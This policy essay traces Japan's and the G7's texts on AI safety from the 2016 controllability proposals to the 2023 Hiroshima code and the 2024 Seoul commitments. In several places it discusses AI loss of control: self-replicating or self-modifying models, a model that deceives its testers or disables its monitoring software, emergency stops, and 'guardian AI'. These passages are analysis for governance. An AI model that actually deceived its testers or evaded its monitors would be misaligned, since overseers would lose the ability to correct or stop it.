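In the interim report, ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 said that a highly autonomous system might go out of control in the fourth stage. The panel also separated risks that experts can estimate, such as accidents with self-driving cars, from uncertain risks whose likelihood and scale nobody can predict. Its example of an uncertain risk was humanity losing control of AI network systems.

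Despite the uncertainty, the panel recommended working through several possible futures in advance, so that governments could react quickly to whichever one occurred. It also discussed the precautionary principle, under which a government may act against serious or irreversible damage before the science is certain. Critics point out that preventing one risk can create another, and the panel left the matter open.

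In June ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 set out what controllability would involve, in three parts:

- Risk assessment. Unintended behaviour might come from many different AIs mixing on one network, from changes that a user or outsider makes to an AI, or from changes that an AI makes to itself.
- Design. Researchers would examine how to limit an AI's capabilities, for instance by restricting its access to the outside world or fitting an emergency stop. They would also examine how to shape its motives, through rules, goals, a procedure for value judgements or a reward function (the formula that scores an AI's behaviour). The system's behaviour should be consistent as well.
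- Management. Someone has to decide who holds the right of control over an AI network system. Researchers would also look at isolating an AI on a separate virtual network, and, in an item new since April, at controlling an AI after a break in the network.

The distinction between capabilities and motives comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which the panel cited for both. Bostrom described two ways to keep a machine far more intelligent than any human from causing harm. One is to restrict what it can do, by confining it, keeping it weak or shutting it down at the first sign of trouble. The other is to give it the right motives. Bostrom thought restrictions would work only for a time, because a sufficiently intelligent machine might find a way around them, so it would eventually need the right motives.

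The people behind the Takamatsu proposal clearly had loss of control in the strong sense in mind. An AI that modifies itself is closely related to the self-replicating models in the Hiroshima code of 2023. Japan brought these ideas to a meeting of G7 ministers but didn't invent them. Besides Bostrom, the panel cited research priorities from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, along with Japanese work on robot law and on ethics for AI researchers. American officials were also interested, and the White House had planned a workshop on AI safety and control in Pittsburgh for June 2016.

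Most items on the list, however, are things to examine. Reading that it was necessary to consider how to set a reward function would not teach a developer how to set one, and hardly anyone in 2016 could have explained how. The list was a good research agenda, but it would have needed years of work before anyone could test a product against it, and some items still need that work.

Perhaps the most practical question was who holds the right of control. Suppose a self-driving car, a traffic network and a manufacturer's cloud service all influence where the car goes. The passenger, the city and the manufacturer might each want to stop it, and an emergency button would not settle which of them should be able to press it. Stopping the car could also be worse than letting it continue, for example on a level crossing.

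### Twenty scenarios

In a trial exercise, also in the June report, ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 imagined what might go wrong and sorted the risks into ten types. Four concern a system that does not work as it should: poor security, network faults, opacity (nobody can find out why a system acted as it did) and loss of control. The other six concern harm to legal rights and interests: accidents, crime, harm to consumers, loss of privacy, damage to human dignity and autonomy, and damage to democracy and government.

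The panel wrote two scenarios for each type, twenty in all, and gave each scenario a stage, a probability from low to high and a scale of damage from small to large. It could also mark a rating as uncertain. It then listed further risks that might follow and suggested how to assess the danger, manage it and tell people about it.

The panel gave seven scenarios its highest rating for damage. They appear below with the other scenario on loss of control, which the panel rated medium.

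| Scenario | Type of risk | Stage | Probability | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder attacks the cloud service behind a robot | Security | 2 | High | Large |
| Unplanned network connections make a robot act unexpectedly | Network | 2 | Low | Large |
| Several AIs jointly operate a robot and nobody can trace why it acted | Opacity | 2 | Medium | Large |
| Hijacked firmware puts a robot out of control | Loss of control | 1 | Low | Large |
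| A driver cannot take over when a partly self-driving car fails | Loss of control | 1 (2020s) | Medium | Medium |
| Self-driving cars share false information and paralyse traffic | Accident | 2 | Low | Large |
| Robots manipulate the information on which people base decisions | Dignity and autonomy | 2 | Medium | Large |
| Discarded robots band together and demand political rights | Democracy and government | 4 | Low | Large |

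Five of the seven belong to the second stage, when AIs begin to work with each other. Only the attack on a cloud service combines large damage with high probability. The panel evidently worried more about many ordinary AIs on the same network than about one brilliant AI. The ratings are expert guesses, and nobody defined "large" in deaths or money, so the pattern is more useful than any single rating.

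In April, ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 had expected loss of control in the last stage. Both scenarios it wrote on the subject turned out to belong to the first stage, so the panel concluded that small, local losses of control could come much earlier than it had thought and needed a response soon.

It also concluded that a security failure, an accident or a loss of control in one AI or robot could spread through the network to others. Safeguards for each machine would not be enough, and someone would have to deal with chains of failures across the whole system. This concern, which the handout does not mention, appears here for the first time in Japan's texts. It returned in 2023, when the Hiroshima code included chain reactions in its list of risks.

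### A robot with hijacked firmware

In the first loss-of-control scenario, for example, an attacker takes over a robot's firmware (the built-in software that runs it) or gives it an improper update, and the robot starts to do things that nobody intended.

The robot could, for example, carry medicines between hospital wards, though the scenario does not include a hospital. ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 put the risk in the first stage because the robot does not need to work with any other AI. The conference rated the probability as low and the damage as large.

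Until technicians restore the robot, the hospital may have no other way to move medicines, because the porters who used to carry them have gone. The loss of control may also spread to other robots, which then operate uncontrollably or stop.

To assess the danger, the hospital or the manufacturer would ask how much harm a hijacked robot could do. A robot that dispenses morphine could do more harm than one that carries bandages at walking pace. They would also look for weak points in the update process, such as a failure to check who sent an update.

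If the robot gets out of control, the staff should first disconnect it from the network, then stop or restart it, and then restore it. Repairing it first would leave it connected, and the fault could spread to other machines on the network. Those responsible should afterwards share information about the incident and explain their response.

This advice is hard to fault for a hospital in 2016, but it depends on the assumptions that the trouble comes from an intruder, the robot is in a known place, somebody can disconnect it, and a restart will remove the problem. Any of these assumptions could fail for a frontier model that has copied itself to other computers, or that behaves well for as long as it detects someone watching. The scenario is a cyberattack that results in a loss of control. An AI whose own aims are the problem would need a different response.

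Most of the twenty scenarios concerned robots or vehicles. The panel chose robots because it is easier to picture how people will use a physical machine and what could go wrong. This was a reasonable way to begin, but it meant the exercise offered little on systems that act only through text and code.

Only one scenario, the one about discarded robots, involves AI turning against people. The panel's proposed responses include a register of robots and advance limits on developing AI that might rebel against humans. The limits are among the strictest measures in the exercise because they would restrict development itself. But they appear in a story about stray robots campaigning for the vote, so an official looking for a serious proposal on loss of control could easily have overlooked them.

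No scenario involves using AI to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Terrorists are mentioned once, when they "enter" Japan by operating a robot from abroad, avoiding immigration control. The report records one opinion that listing risks might slow the response to unknown risks not on the list. Something like this happened with weapons, which the Japanese texts of 2016 did not cover.

### Doubts about a guideline

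In October 2016 a successor to the panel met to turn the eight principles into a full guideline. One member, Koichi Hori, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, asked whether there was any point in drawing one up when giant American companies were already ahead in research, development and commercial use. Hori also asked who was supposed to follow it, when, how, and for what kind of AI. In a draft essay attached to *「ＡＩ研究開発ガイドライン」へむけて*, Hori (2016) wrote that citizens, not governments, should decide on AI ethics, and described having considered telling the committee that it was meaningless, "but I am not so brave".

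The question about American companies was the hardest for Japan to answer. A Japanese guideline could influence them only if their government adopted it or customers insisted on it, and the United States had not even joined the study of possible principles.

Hori still argued for the guideline. Drawing on the political scientist Debora Spar, Hori said that rules for a new technology usually come last, after invention, easy profits and a period of anarchy in which strong firms try for a monopoly. Hori argued that AI was moving too fast to wait that long, so the rules had to develop alongside the technology.

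Hori called controllability the most important of the guidelines in the essay. Engineers had always built machines that people could control if necessary, even machines that ran by themselves. AI was different because it could learn and change itself, and because its place in complicated networks could produce results that no one had predicted. Hori cited Bostrom here as well. A table in the essay ranks seventeen public anxieties about AI from the most abstract to the most concrete, with human extinction first and use by terrorists eleventh. Hori did not dismiss either, but had no clear answers.

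Hori raised an objection to a controllability guideline. Some people predict a "singularity", after which machines surpass human intelligence. If control fails at that point by definition, a guideline that requires control may be useless. Hori answered that people should take whatever measures they can to avoid reaching that state. One such measure was "guardian AI", AI systems that watch other AI systems and intervene before something bad happens, much like antivirus software. This might well help with networks too large for people to supervise, but people would also have to control the guardians, and a fault shared by guardians and ordinary systems could disable both.

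Hori also thought companies would follow a good guideline because people would prefer products from companies that complied. This argument again relies on market trust, which offers little protection against catastrophic risks.

Preferred Networks, a machine-learning firm in Tokyo, raised a different difficulty in 2018. It asked that general AI, with abilities as broad as a person's, be distinguished from the systems that already existed. The request makes sense if one reads the panel's list as a business would. Network isolation and emergency stops are ordinary engineering for a maker of factory robots, but the motives of a superintelligent machine have nothing to do with its products. A single guideline for both would either burden the firm with remote dangers or cover them inadequately.

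The separation could have helped with frontier risk if governments had then written a second, stricter text for general AI. It could also have given them a polite way to postpone the subject. The 2019 principles apply to all AI systems, including simple ones such as spam filters, and the G7 did not produce a text specifically for the most advanced systems until Hiroshima.

### From human control to human-centred AI

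The G7's language had already begun to change in 2017. At Turin that September, under Italy's presidency, ministers agreed on a vision of "human-centric A.I." that drives innovation and growth in the digital economy. In the passages Tsuchiya quoted from their declaration, they wanted an exchange of views focused on economic growth and social well-being. AI that is "human-centric" serves people's interests, which is different from being "under human control." A navigation app can serve people very well even if they have no idea how to correct it, and people may get no benefit from a machine they can switch off at any moment.

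Tsuchiya discusses Turin and then an OECD conference on AI. The OECD then became the main forum for international principles. In Japan, the communications ministry's 2017 draft guidelines for AI development kept a principle of controllability. Draft principles for the use of AI followed in 2018, and the government adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019.

The OECD adopted its principles in May 2019, and the G20 ministers repeated the wording on safety in the annex to their Tsukuba statement that June. The table compares the Takamatsu handout with those texts and with the OECD's 2024 revision.

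| Subject | Takamatsu proposal, 2016 | OECD and G20, 2019 | OECD, revised 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans can control the system | Safeguards "such as capacity for human determination" | Safeguards such as "human agency and oversight"; means to override, repair or decommission a system |
| Security | The system is robust and dependable | The system is robust and secure throughout its life | As in 2019, with no unreasonable security risk |
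| Safety | Developers consider danger to life and body | The system poses no "unreasonable safety risk", even under foreseeable misuse | As in 2019 |

The 2019 text is better than the handout on safety and security. It covers the whole life of a system, from design to retirement, while the handout is about research and development. Under the 2019 text, systems should work properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions. Those who build and run them should keep records that let others trace what happened, and should manage risks continuously. The mention of misuse matters most here. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is a foreseeable misuse, although the OECD did not mention such weapons, and nothing in the handout comes as close to addressing that risk.

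The word "unreasonable" allows for some risk, since a text that forbade all risk would forbid every useful machine, including cars. But the OECD did not define which risks are reasonable, so in practice the developer decides.

Control fared worse, going from a principle of its own at Takamatsu, with the strong verb "ensuring", to an example of a safeguard in 2019. The 2019 text put it in a principle about human rights, fairness and democratic values, and called for it only where it is "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of art". The text's term, "human determination", most naturally means that a person, not a program, makes the decision. A bank could satisfy it by having an employee sign each loan refusal, whether or not anyone could shut the system down.

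The 2019 principles omit everything more specific in the panel's work, including emergency stops, limits on capability, AI that modifies itself, an AI's motives, and failures that spread through networks. Even the OECD's definition of an AI system at the time assumed "human-defined objectives". The case that worried Bostrom, an AI that had acquired aims its makers never gave it, did not fit the definition very well.

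The losses came before the G20, first among G7 governments at Takamatsu and Turin and then in the drafting of the OECD principles. Most of the governments involved were Japan's allies. The OECD had settled the text before the G20 ministers met, and the ministers adopted its safety wording unchanged. The dates therefore do not support blaming the losses on Japan's need for China and Russia to agree at the G20.

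Japan's role is less clear. It proposed controllability in 2016 and most of the other governments did not take it up, so Japan seems to have lacked support for the idea rather than weakened it. But in 2019 Japan chaired the meeting that extended the softer version to the rest of the G20. The published texts do not show whether its negotiators tried to restore the stronger wording.

In May 2024, at a ministerial meeting that Japan chaired, the OECD revised its principles and brought back a version of the emergency stop. Under a new clause, "mechanisms should be in place, as appropriate" so that people can override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour". The second condition would cover a model that deceives its testers, even if it has not yet harmed anybody. The OECD had also changed its definition of an AI system to include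 implicit objectives, so the definition now covers an AI whose aims differ from its makers' instructions.

The clause does not specify who must provide the mechanisms, who decides that a behaviour is undesired, or how soon the system must stop. It also works poorly for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot decommission copies on other people's computers.

The OECD's 2024 revision is also not good evidence that the Takamatsu proposal succeeded after a delay. By then ChatGPT had drawn governments' attention to general-purpose AI, the G7 had published the Hiroshima code, and the OECD attributed the revision to the rise of general-purpose and generative AI. The G20's 2019 annex was not revised, so the text that China and Russia accepted still has no provision for overriding an AI system or shutting it down.

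## What the 2023 Hiroshima code says about severe risks

Action 1 of the eleven in the Hiroshima code of October 2023 lists seven kinds of risk that developers should consider when they test a model. The list includes several examples of misuse, such as biological weapons, as well as models that copy themselves and events that could harm an entire city. The G20 principles of 2019 covered foreseeable misuse but gave no examples. The code's value for frontier risk depends largely on this list and the sentence that introduces it.

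### The seven risks in Action 1

Under Action 1, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They should test in secure environments and at several checkpoints, especially before release. In the version Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, the list of risks follows a statement that organisations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate".

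The code's list of risks opens with CBRN risks, such as an AI system that might lower the barriers to designing, acquiring or using a weapon. The entry mentions "non-state actors", which would include a terrorist group or a lone chemist. This emphasis is sensible because a state with a weapons programme already employs experts and gains less from a chatbot. But the code has no scale for how much a model lowers these barriers, and one that finds the mistake in a failed experiment lowers them far more than one that summarises a microbiology textbook.

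The entry on offensive cyber capability covers finding software flaws, exploiting them and using them in an operation. The drafters added that such abilities can also help defenders and "might be appropriate to include in a system". A developer that finds a strong hacking ability in its model can therefore sell the model with that ability, if it decides customers will find it useful, without departing from the code.

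The code next lists risks to health and safety, including the effects of a system's use of tools and its interaction with other systems. Its examples are control of physical equipment and interference with critical infrastructure. This entry can apply without an attacker, since a model with access to a water company's controls might open the wrong valve by mistake. It is also the entry most closely related to the robots and self-driving cars in Japan's 2016 expert report.

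Only one entry is about loss of control, and it concerns models that copy themselves or train other models. Testers had looked for self-replication before the G7 took it up. OpenAI's March 2023 documentation for GPT-4 described a test of whether the model could spread by setting up an open-source language model on a new server, as Information Age reported. The training of other models is harder to interpret, because the code covers two very different cases in the same three words. Developers routinely use a large model to produce training material for a smaller one, and few people would call that an emergency. It would be more worrying if a model trained a successor that its developers had not asked for and could not inspect.

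The entry on self-copying is also narrow. A model can escape control without copying itself, for example by deceiving its testers or disabling the software that monitors it, and the list includes neither. The code also has no emergency stop, which the Japanese experts discussed in 2016, or anything like the override that the OECD added to its principles in 2024.

Two entries concern harm to society and politics. One covers bias, discrimination and breaches of the law, including privacy law. The other covers threats to democracy and human rights, including disinformation and harm to privacy. These harms can ruin lives and perhaps elections, but courts, regulators and voters can usually still respond afterwards.

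The list ends with the risk of a "chain reaction with considerable negative effects" on as much as an entire city, field of activity or community. This is the only entry defined by the size of the harm rather than its cause. It would cover the hypothetical banks that all rely on one faulty model. It is probably the hardest risk on the list to test for, since a developer may not know which hospitals and power companies depend on its model. The entry sets no minimum level of harm, because harm "up to" an entire city includes harm to a single street.

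By this count, five of the seven entries can involve a catastrophe, a much larger share than in any earlier text that Japan proposed or chaired. Some of the five also have everyday versions, though. A developer could devote attention to "offensive cyber capabilities" by checking that its model refuses to write scam emails. Severe risks also take up little of the document. Weapons, self-replication and critical infrastructure do not appear by name in the other ten actions, whose subjects include watermarks, technical standards and copyright.

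The companion text, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, omits the code's list of risks. Its first principle has the same language on testing as the code, but the principles contain only a general sentence about terrorism and nothing on CBRN weapons or self-replication.

### Testing, disclosure and model weights

Under Action 1 of the code, developers should combine their own tests with "independent external testing", including red-teaming, in which testers attack a model as a hostile user would. The code does not specify who counts as independent, or how much access outside testers should have and for how long. A two-day test by a consultant using the public chat window would qualify. So would a month-long test by a government institute using a version of the model without safeguards, which would be far more likely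 to find a dangerous ability.

Under Action 2, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse after release, and take "appropriate action". A company can do this fairly well if it runs the model on its own servers, because it can study requests and close accounts, but it cannot see what people do with a model that anyone can download.

Under Action 3, a developer should publish a report for each significant new release, with details of its safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming on whether the model was fit to leave development. This is one of the code's better provisions, because readers could compare what the developer found with what it then did. However, the action covers only releases, so a company that uses a powerful model only in its own laboratories has no report to publish.

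Action 4 covers information that is too sensitive for a public report. Developers should responsibly share the following with other companies, researchers and, only "as appropriate", the relevant authorities: evaluation reports, evidence of "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities" and attempts by "AI actors" to get around safeguards. The OECD uses "AI actors" to mean people and organisations, so a model that got around its own safeguards would presumably fall under unintended capabilities. Action 4 sets no deadline, so a developer could tell a government about a dangerous capability before release or a year after it.

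Action 6, on protecting model weights, is more concrete. Developers should keep the weights in a secure environment, limit access to them and set up a programme to detect insider threats. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and can usually train away its refusals, so good security supports every other safeguard. But the stated aim is to prevent "unsanctioned release" and unauthorised access. This doesn't cover a developer that publishes its weights on purpose, although anyone who downloads them can remove the refusals in the same way.

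The preamble contains the closest thing to a rule about stopping. Organisations should not develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that "facilitate terrorism, promote criminal misuse, or pose substantial risks to safety". The G7 described such conduct as "not acceptable", the firmest language in the document, but the preamble gives no measure of "substantial". The guiding principles use a slightly different phrase, "*enable* criminal misuse", which would more clearly cover a model that answers a poisoner's questions, since its developer could deny promoting the crime.

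### What "as appropriate" allows

The word "appropriate" occurs more than thirty times in the code, with two different effects. The code's call for "appropriate mitigation" means that a developer should do some mitigation, but leaves open how much. When the code calls for attention to the listed risks "as appropriate", it leaves open whether the developer should do anything about a given risk.

Some of this is justified. A company whose model only generates music does not need to test whether it could help someone make nerve agents. The G7 also wanted developers to act in proportion to the risks, which should mean very strict measures for a very dangerous model. A conscientious developer who read the code this way could derive a demanding programme from it, but a less conscientious one could judge the danger to be low and do little, and nothing in the text would show that it had misread its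 duties.

The main verb is also weak. A developer could "devote attention" to a risk by running a six-month trial with outside biologists or by putting it on a meeting agenda. Elsewhere the code uses "should" for most of its requests and "are encouraged to" for the rest. In one place organisations are merely "encouraged to consider" rewards for outsiders who report flaws, so a developer could comply by considering the idea and rejecting it.

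"Commit" is an odd verb here, because the G7 governments published the code and no developer had signed it. On the day of publication, the European Commission expected to announce the first signatories "in the near future", according to its press release, *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023). Another passage in Action 1 refers to "organizations making these commitments", although the code is a list of actions. The drafters seem to have taken the wording from a text that companies had agreed to.

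### The White House commitments

That text was almost certainly the White House's eight voluntary commitments of July 2023. A summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), lists the original seven companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

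The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Under the opening commitment, companies test their models for a list of risks, and the first four entries of the Hiroshima list closely follow that list. Both contain the same phrase about lower "barriers to entry" for weapons, the same three cyber activities and the same remark about useful defensive applications. The G7 code mistakenly drops the comma from the American text's "design, acquisition", but the sentence is otherwise identical, so the two versions are very unlikely to have been written independently.

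The differences are more informative.

| Subject | White House commitments, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Generative models more powerful overall than any then released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 | "The most advanced AI systems", without a test for which these are |
| Duty towards the listed risks | "Significant attention" | "Attention", "as appropriate" |
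| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological | Adds nuclear weapons and non-state actors |
| Cyber capability | Ways in which systems can "aid" attacks | Ways in which systems can "enable" attacks |
| Physical systems | Capacity to control them | Adds interference with critical infrastructure |
| Loss of control | Self-replication | Adds the training of other models |
| Society | Bias and discrimination | Adds privacy, breaches of law, democracy and human rights |
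| Chain reactions | None | Up to an entire city, field of activity or community |
| Rewards for finding flaws | Companies commit to offer them | Organisations "are encouraged to consider" them |

The G7 thus lengthened the list but weakened the duty. It removed "significant" and added "as appropriate". The change from "aid" to "enable" may be accidental, but it could matter. If a model halves the time a skilled hacker needs for an attack, it has aided the attack, but a developer could argue that it didn't enable it because the hacker could have carried it out anyway.

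The code has better coverage than the White House commitments. The commitments on testing applied to major public releases of models stronger than those already on the market, so a company had no duty under them to go back and test GPT-4. The code covers development as well as release, and it includes the best existing systems. The American definition has the advantage that outsiders could use evidence to argue about whether a new model met it, by comparing that model with a named old one.

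Neither text sets a risk threshold. The American companies promised to look for dangerous abilities and report on them, but they set no level at which they would stop. The G7 weakened the American language on attention and on rewards, but it had no stopping rule to remove. Both texts were meant to be temporary. The White House presented the American commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation on the same issues came into force.

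### Drafts from Washington and Brussels

The American influence was public. In the same document the White House promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct", and Blinken and Raimondo wrote a few days later that this would happen through the Hiroshima process. The European Union had been involved even earlier. On 31 May 2023 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition and digital chief, announced that the EU and the United States were drafting a voluntary code for AI companies. They planned to present it to the G7 as a joint transatlantic proposal, according to Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023). Vestager mentioned risk audits and transparency as subjects.

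The G7's working group on the Hiroshima process first met on the same day, according to *AIに関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成AIのインパクト* (2023), a Japanese account of the negotiations by 上河辺康子 of the digital-economy foundation JIPDEC. Two of the largest participants therefore had a plan for the code before the group had done any work.

Malgieri and Kamath (2023) wrote in *Generative AI*, a report for the Brussels think tank CERRE, that the principles and the code were "based on EU and US drafts", but they gave no source. The matching sentences are enough to prove the claim about a US draft. The claim about an EU draft depends on Vestager's plan and on the European Commission's own statement that it had worked on the code with G7 partners since May. The new wording on data protection, legal compliance and human rights is the kind European officials would have asked for, but other governments cared about these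 subjects too.

On 7 September the G7 (2023) published an interim version of the code, a statement by its digital ministers with ten draft principles. Eight of them correspond to the eight White House commitments, in a different order and sometimes in nearly the same words, such as those on "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The other two cover risk-management policies and technical standards. An eleventh principle, on data and intellectual property, had been added by October.

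The September draft has no list of severe risks. Its first principle is to take safety measures and "consider societal risks" before release, and the statement never mentions weapons or self-replication. Going by the published record, the list was added in the last eight weeks of drafting. A private draft may well have included it earlier, since the American original was available from July.

Outsiders had little time to influence the result. The European Commission surveyed interested parties in October, the same month the leaders approved the texts. Malgieri and Kamath report that CERRE used the survey to recommend tiered obligations for high-risk uses of general-purpose models. The final code instead has a single set of actions, to be applied in proportion to the risks.

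### What governments ranked highest

While the US government was negotiating with American companies, Japan sent the G7 members a questionnaire in June 2023 asking what worried them about AI, and had the OECD analyse the answers over the summer. 上河辺 reports that every respondent named disinformation and the manipulation of opinion that comes with it, and that most named infringement of intellectual property and threats to privacy.

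Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, told Canadian members of parliament that the ranking put disinformation first, copyright second and privacy third, followed by bias and discrimination (openparliament.ca). He cited the result again in testimony on 25 October, five days before the G7 published the code (openparliament.ca, 2023). A privacy commissioner has an obvious reason to draw attention to privacy, but the order is consistent with the Japanese account. The ministers' September statement lists similar concerns, with "security and safety" last.

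The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* presents the answers as a snapshot of trends in the first half of 2023. A question about the top risks tends to favour problems that officials are already dealing with. A government might think an engineered epidemic far worse than fake news and still leave it off a short list because it seemed unlikely or distant.

If the governments' ranking in the questionnaire had shaped the list in Action 1, disinformation would probably have been near the top. Instead, it is in the sixth of seven entries, after weapons, hacking, infrastructure, self-replication and bias, and the list roughly follows the order of the White House text. The severe risks seem to have entered the code because the United States already had language for them, not because the G7 as a whole had ranked them first.

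### What can be shown of Japan's part

Japan's communications ministry, together with the Digital Agency and the economy ministry, set up the working group that Iida chaired. Japan also wrote and distributed the questionnaire, and its communications minister, Takeaki Matsumoto, chaired the ministers' meeting of 7 September. The meeting was held online and lasted one hour, according to *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023), from Japan's Cabinet Office. An hour is hardly long enough to negotiate a text, so officials must have done most of the drafting beforehand, in the group that Japan chaired.

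None of this links Japan to a particular sentence about severe risk. The best candidate for a Japanese origin is the entry on chain reactions, which has no counterpart in the White House list and resembles a 2016 warning from Japan's expert panel that a fault in one machine could spread through a network to others. But the panel was writing about connected robots and AI systems, while the entry covers any "particular event" and doesn't mention networks. A European or American official could have proposed it without having heard of the panel.

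The code contains no trace of Japan's old idea of controllability, such as a duty to be able to shut a system down. This suggests that Japanese officials were not pressing the idea in 2023, though they may have tried and failed, or thought that the entry on self-replication was enough.

Japan's provable contribution is therefore to the process. It kept eight parties with different plans for regulation working on one text and finished within the year. On the content, the questionnaire suggests that Japan began by asking the parties for their views, which were mostly about disinformation.

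### A dangerous test result, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a company six weeks from releasing a new model has followed Action 1 and asked biologists to run a trial. Eighty volunteers without laboratory training try to plan a harmless procedure that stands in for producing a pathogen. Three of the forty with only a search engine produce a workable plan, compared with twelve of the forty who also have the model, so the model gives meaningful help towards a biological weapon.

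The company should record the result, because the code calls for developers to document their tests and track the decisions they make during development. It should also have some independent testing. Suppose it sends the model to an outside laboratory, which repeats the trial and gets similar numbers. The laboratory now knows about the danger but has no say in the release.

The company should then apply "appropriate mitigation". It trains the model to refuse questions about dangerous organisms and adds a filter that blocks suspicious conversations. In a new trial, six of forty volunteers succeed, half as many as before but still twice as many as with the search engine alone. The code's aim is that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks", but the managers who have announced a launch date decide whether six in forty is unreasonable.

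One of them might cite the preamble's statement that nobody should deploy a system in a way that facilitates terrorism or poses substantial risks to safety. This is the best argument in the code for holding the model back. A colleague could answer that the company's terms of service forbid such use, that most volunteers still failed, and that the remaining risk is not substantial. Neither of them can appeal to anyone outside the company.

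Under Action 4, companies should share information on dangerous capabilities with the relevant authorities, as appropriate. A company that found such a capability might call a government safety institute immediately. Officials could then offer advice or use their powers under national law, but the code gives them no new ones. The company could also conclude that its result was preliminary or commercially sensitive, and report it only after the launch.

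If the company releases the model, it should publish a report that includes the red-teaming results. Some discretion is reasonable, because a complete account might help an attacker by showing which parts of the task the model is good at. But the same discretion would let the company write that it had "evaluated biological risks and applied mitigations", which is true but leaves out the six volunteers. The company should also protect the weights from theft and monitor users for misuse. The code also would not clearly forbid it from letting people download the weights, although the refusals and the filter would then offer very little protection.

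The code sets out actions for the company at each step, but the company alone decides whether to release its model. If one company released a model and a competitor with identical results cancelled its release, both could truthfully report that they had followed the code.

A defender of the code could still argue that without it, the company might never have run the trial, and there would be no record for a journalist, a court or a worried employee to find. That is a real benefit only if the company would not have tested anyway, and the seven companies at the White House had already promised to test.

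### The thresholds of the Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are also voluntary, supplied what the code lacked. The British and South Korean governments announced them at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, seven months after the code. Sixteen companies accepted them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu. Four more joined later, but none of the twenty was Japanese.

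Each company promised to set thresholds in advance at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company could reduce them adequately. It would explain how it planned to stay below these thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies were to publish safety frameworks with these details by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

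Suppose the company in the imaginary trial had published a commitment not to release a model that doubles the success rate of untrained people. Six successes against three would meet that threshold, which would change the argument among the managers. The company could still break the commitment, but it could no longer say that it had simply weighed the risks and found them reasonable.

The Seoul summit also showed that a common number was unnecessary, and critics can fairly hold that against the Hiroshima code. In the code's defence, only a few developers had tried to write such a policy by October 2023, and Anthropic had published its first version only a month earlier. The field changed a lot in the seven months between the code and the summit, and the G7 could have updated the code once the idea had caught on.

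The Seoul text also has weaknesses. Companies choose their own thresholds, and no outside body has to approve them. The commitments refer to "severe risks" without the G7's detailed list. A company could set a careful threshold for cyberattacks and none for chain reactions.

Not every company met the Paris deadline. By late 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. The commitments have no expiry date, but they are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own framework. OpenAI did so in April 2025, when it added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If requirements loosen when a competitor ignores them, they offer the least protection when companies are under the most pressure to release.

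### The five questions applied

The table compares the three Japanese-led texts on the questions raised at the start, with the Seoul commitments as a reference point. The first row shows the clearest progress from 2016 to 2023. None of the three texts includes a threshold.

| Question | Takamatsu proposal, 2016 | G20 AI Principles, 2019 | Hiroshima code, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
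| Is the risk in the text by name? | Loss of control only by implication; no weapons | No; foreseeable misuse in general | Yes: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, infrastructure, self-replication, chain reactions | Only as "severe risks" |
| Who must act? | Researchers and developers for some principles; nobody in particular for controllability | Everyone with a role in an AI system | Organisations that develop the most advanced systems | The companies that signed |
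| Is there a risk threshold? | No | No | No; a general warning against "substantial risks" | Yes, but each company sets its own |
| Who checks? | Nobody | Nobody | The developer, with outside testers it selects; the G7 promised monitoring tools | The company, with some disclosure to the public and governments |
| What follows from a breach? | Nothing | Nothing | No penalty; possible damage to reputation | No penalty; possible damage to reputation |

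## What companies have reported under the Hiroshima code

By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 sets of answers to its questionnaire on the Hiroshima code. Respondents included OpenAI and Anthropic, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and a school in South Korea. The answers are the most direct evidence of whether the code changed what developers do about severe risks, or at least gave outsiders new information. On frontier risk, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly repeated or cited what they had already published.

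### Thirty-nine questions

The OECD tested a draft questionnaire in the summer of 2024 with 20 organisations from ten countries, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The version that opened in February 2025 has 39 questions in seven sections.

| Section | Questions | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How the organisation classifies, finds and tests for risks; use of outside experts |
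| Risk management and information security | 8 | Safeguards, data quality, copyright, privacy, protection of model weights |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Public documents on what systems can do and how they performed in tests |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Staff training, records of incidents, sharing of information about them |
| Content authentication | 2 | Labels and watermarks |
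| Research and investment | 4 | Safety research, social and environmental risks |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Benefits of AI, education, the UN's development goals |

The OECD estimates that the form takes three to four hours, or about five or six minutes a question.

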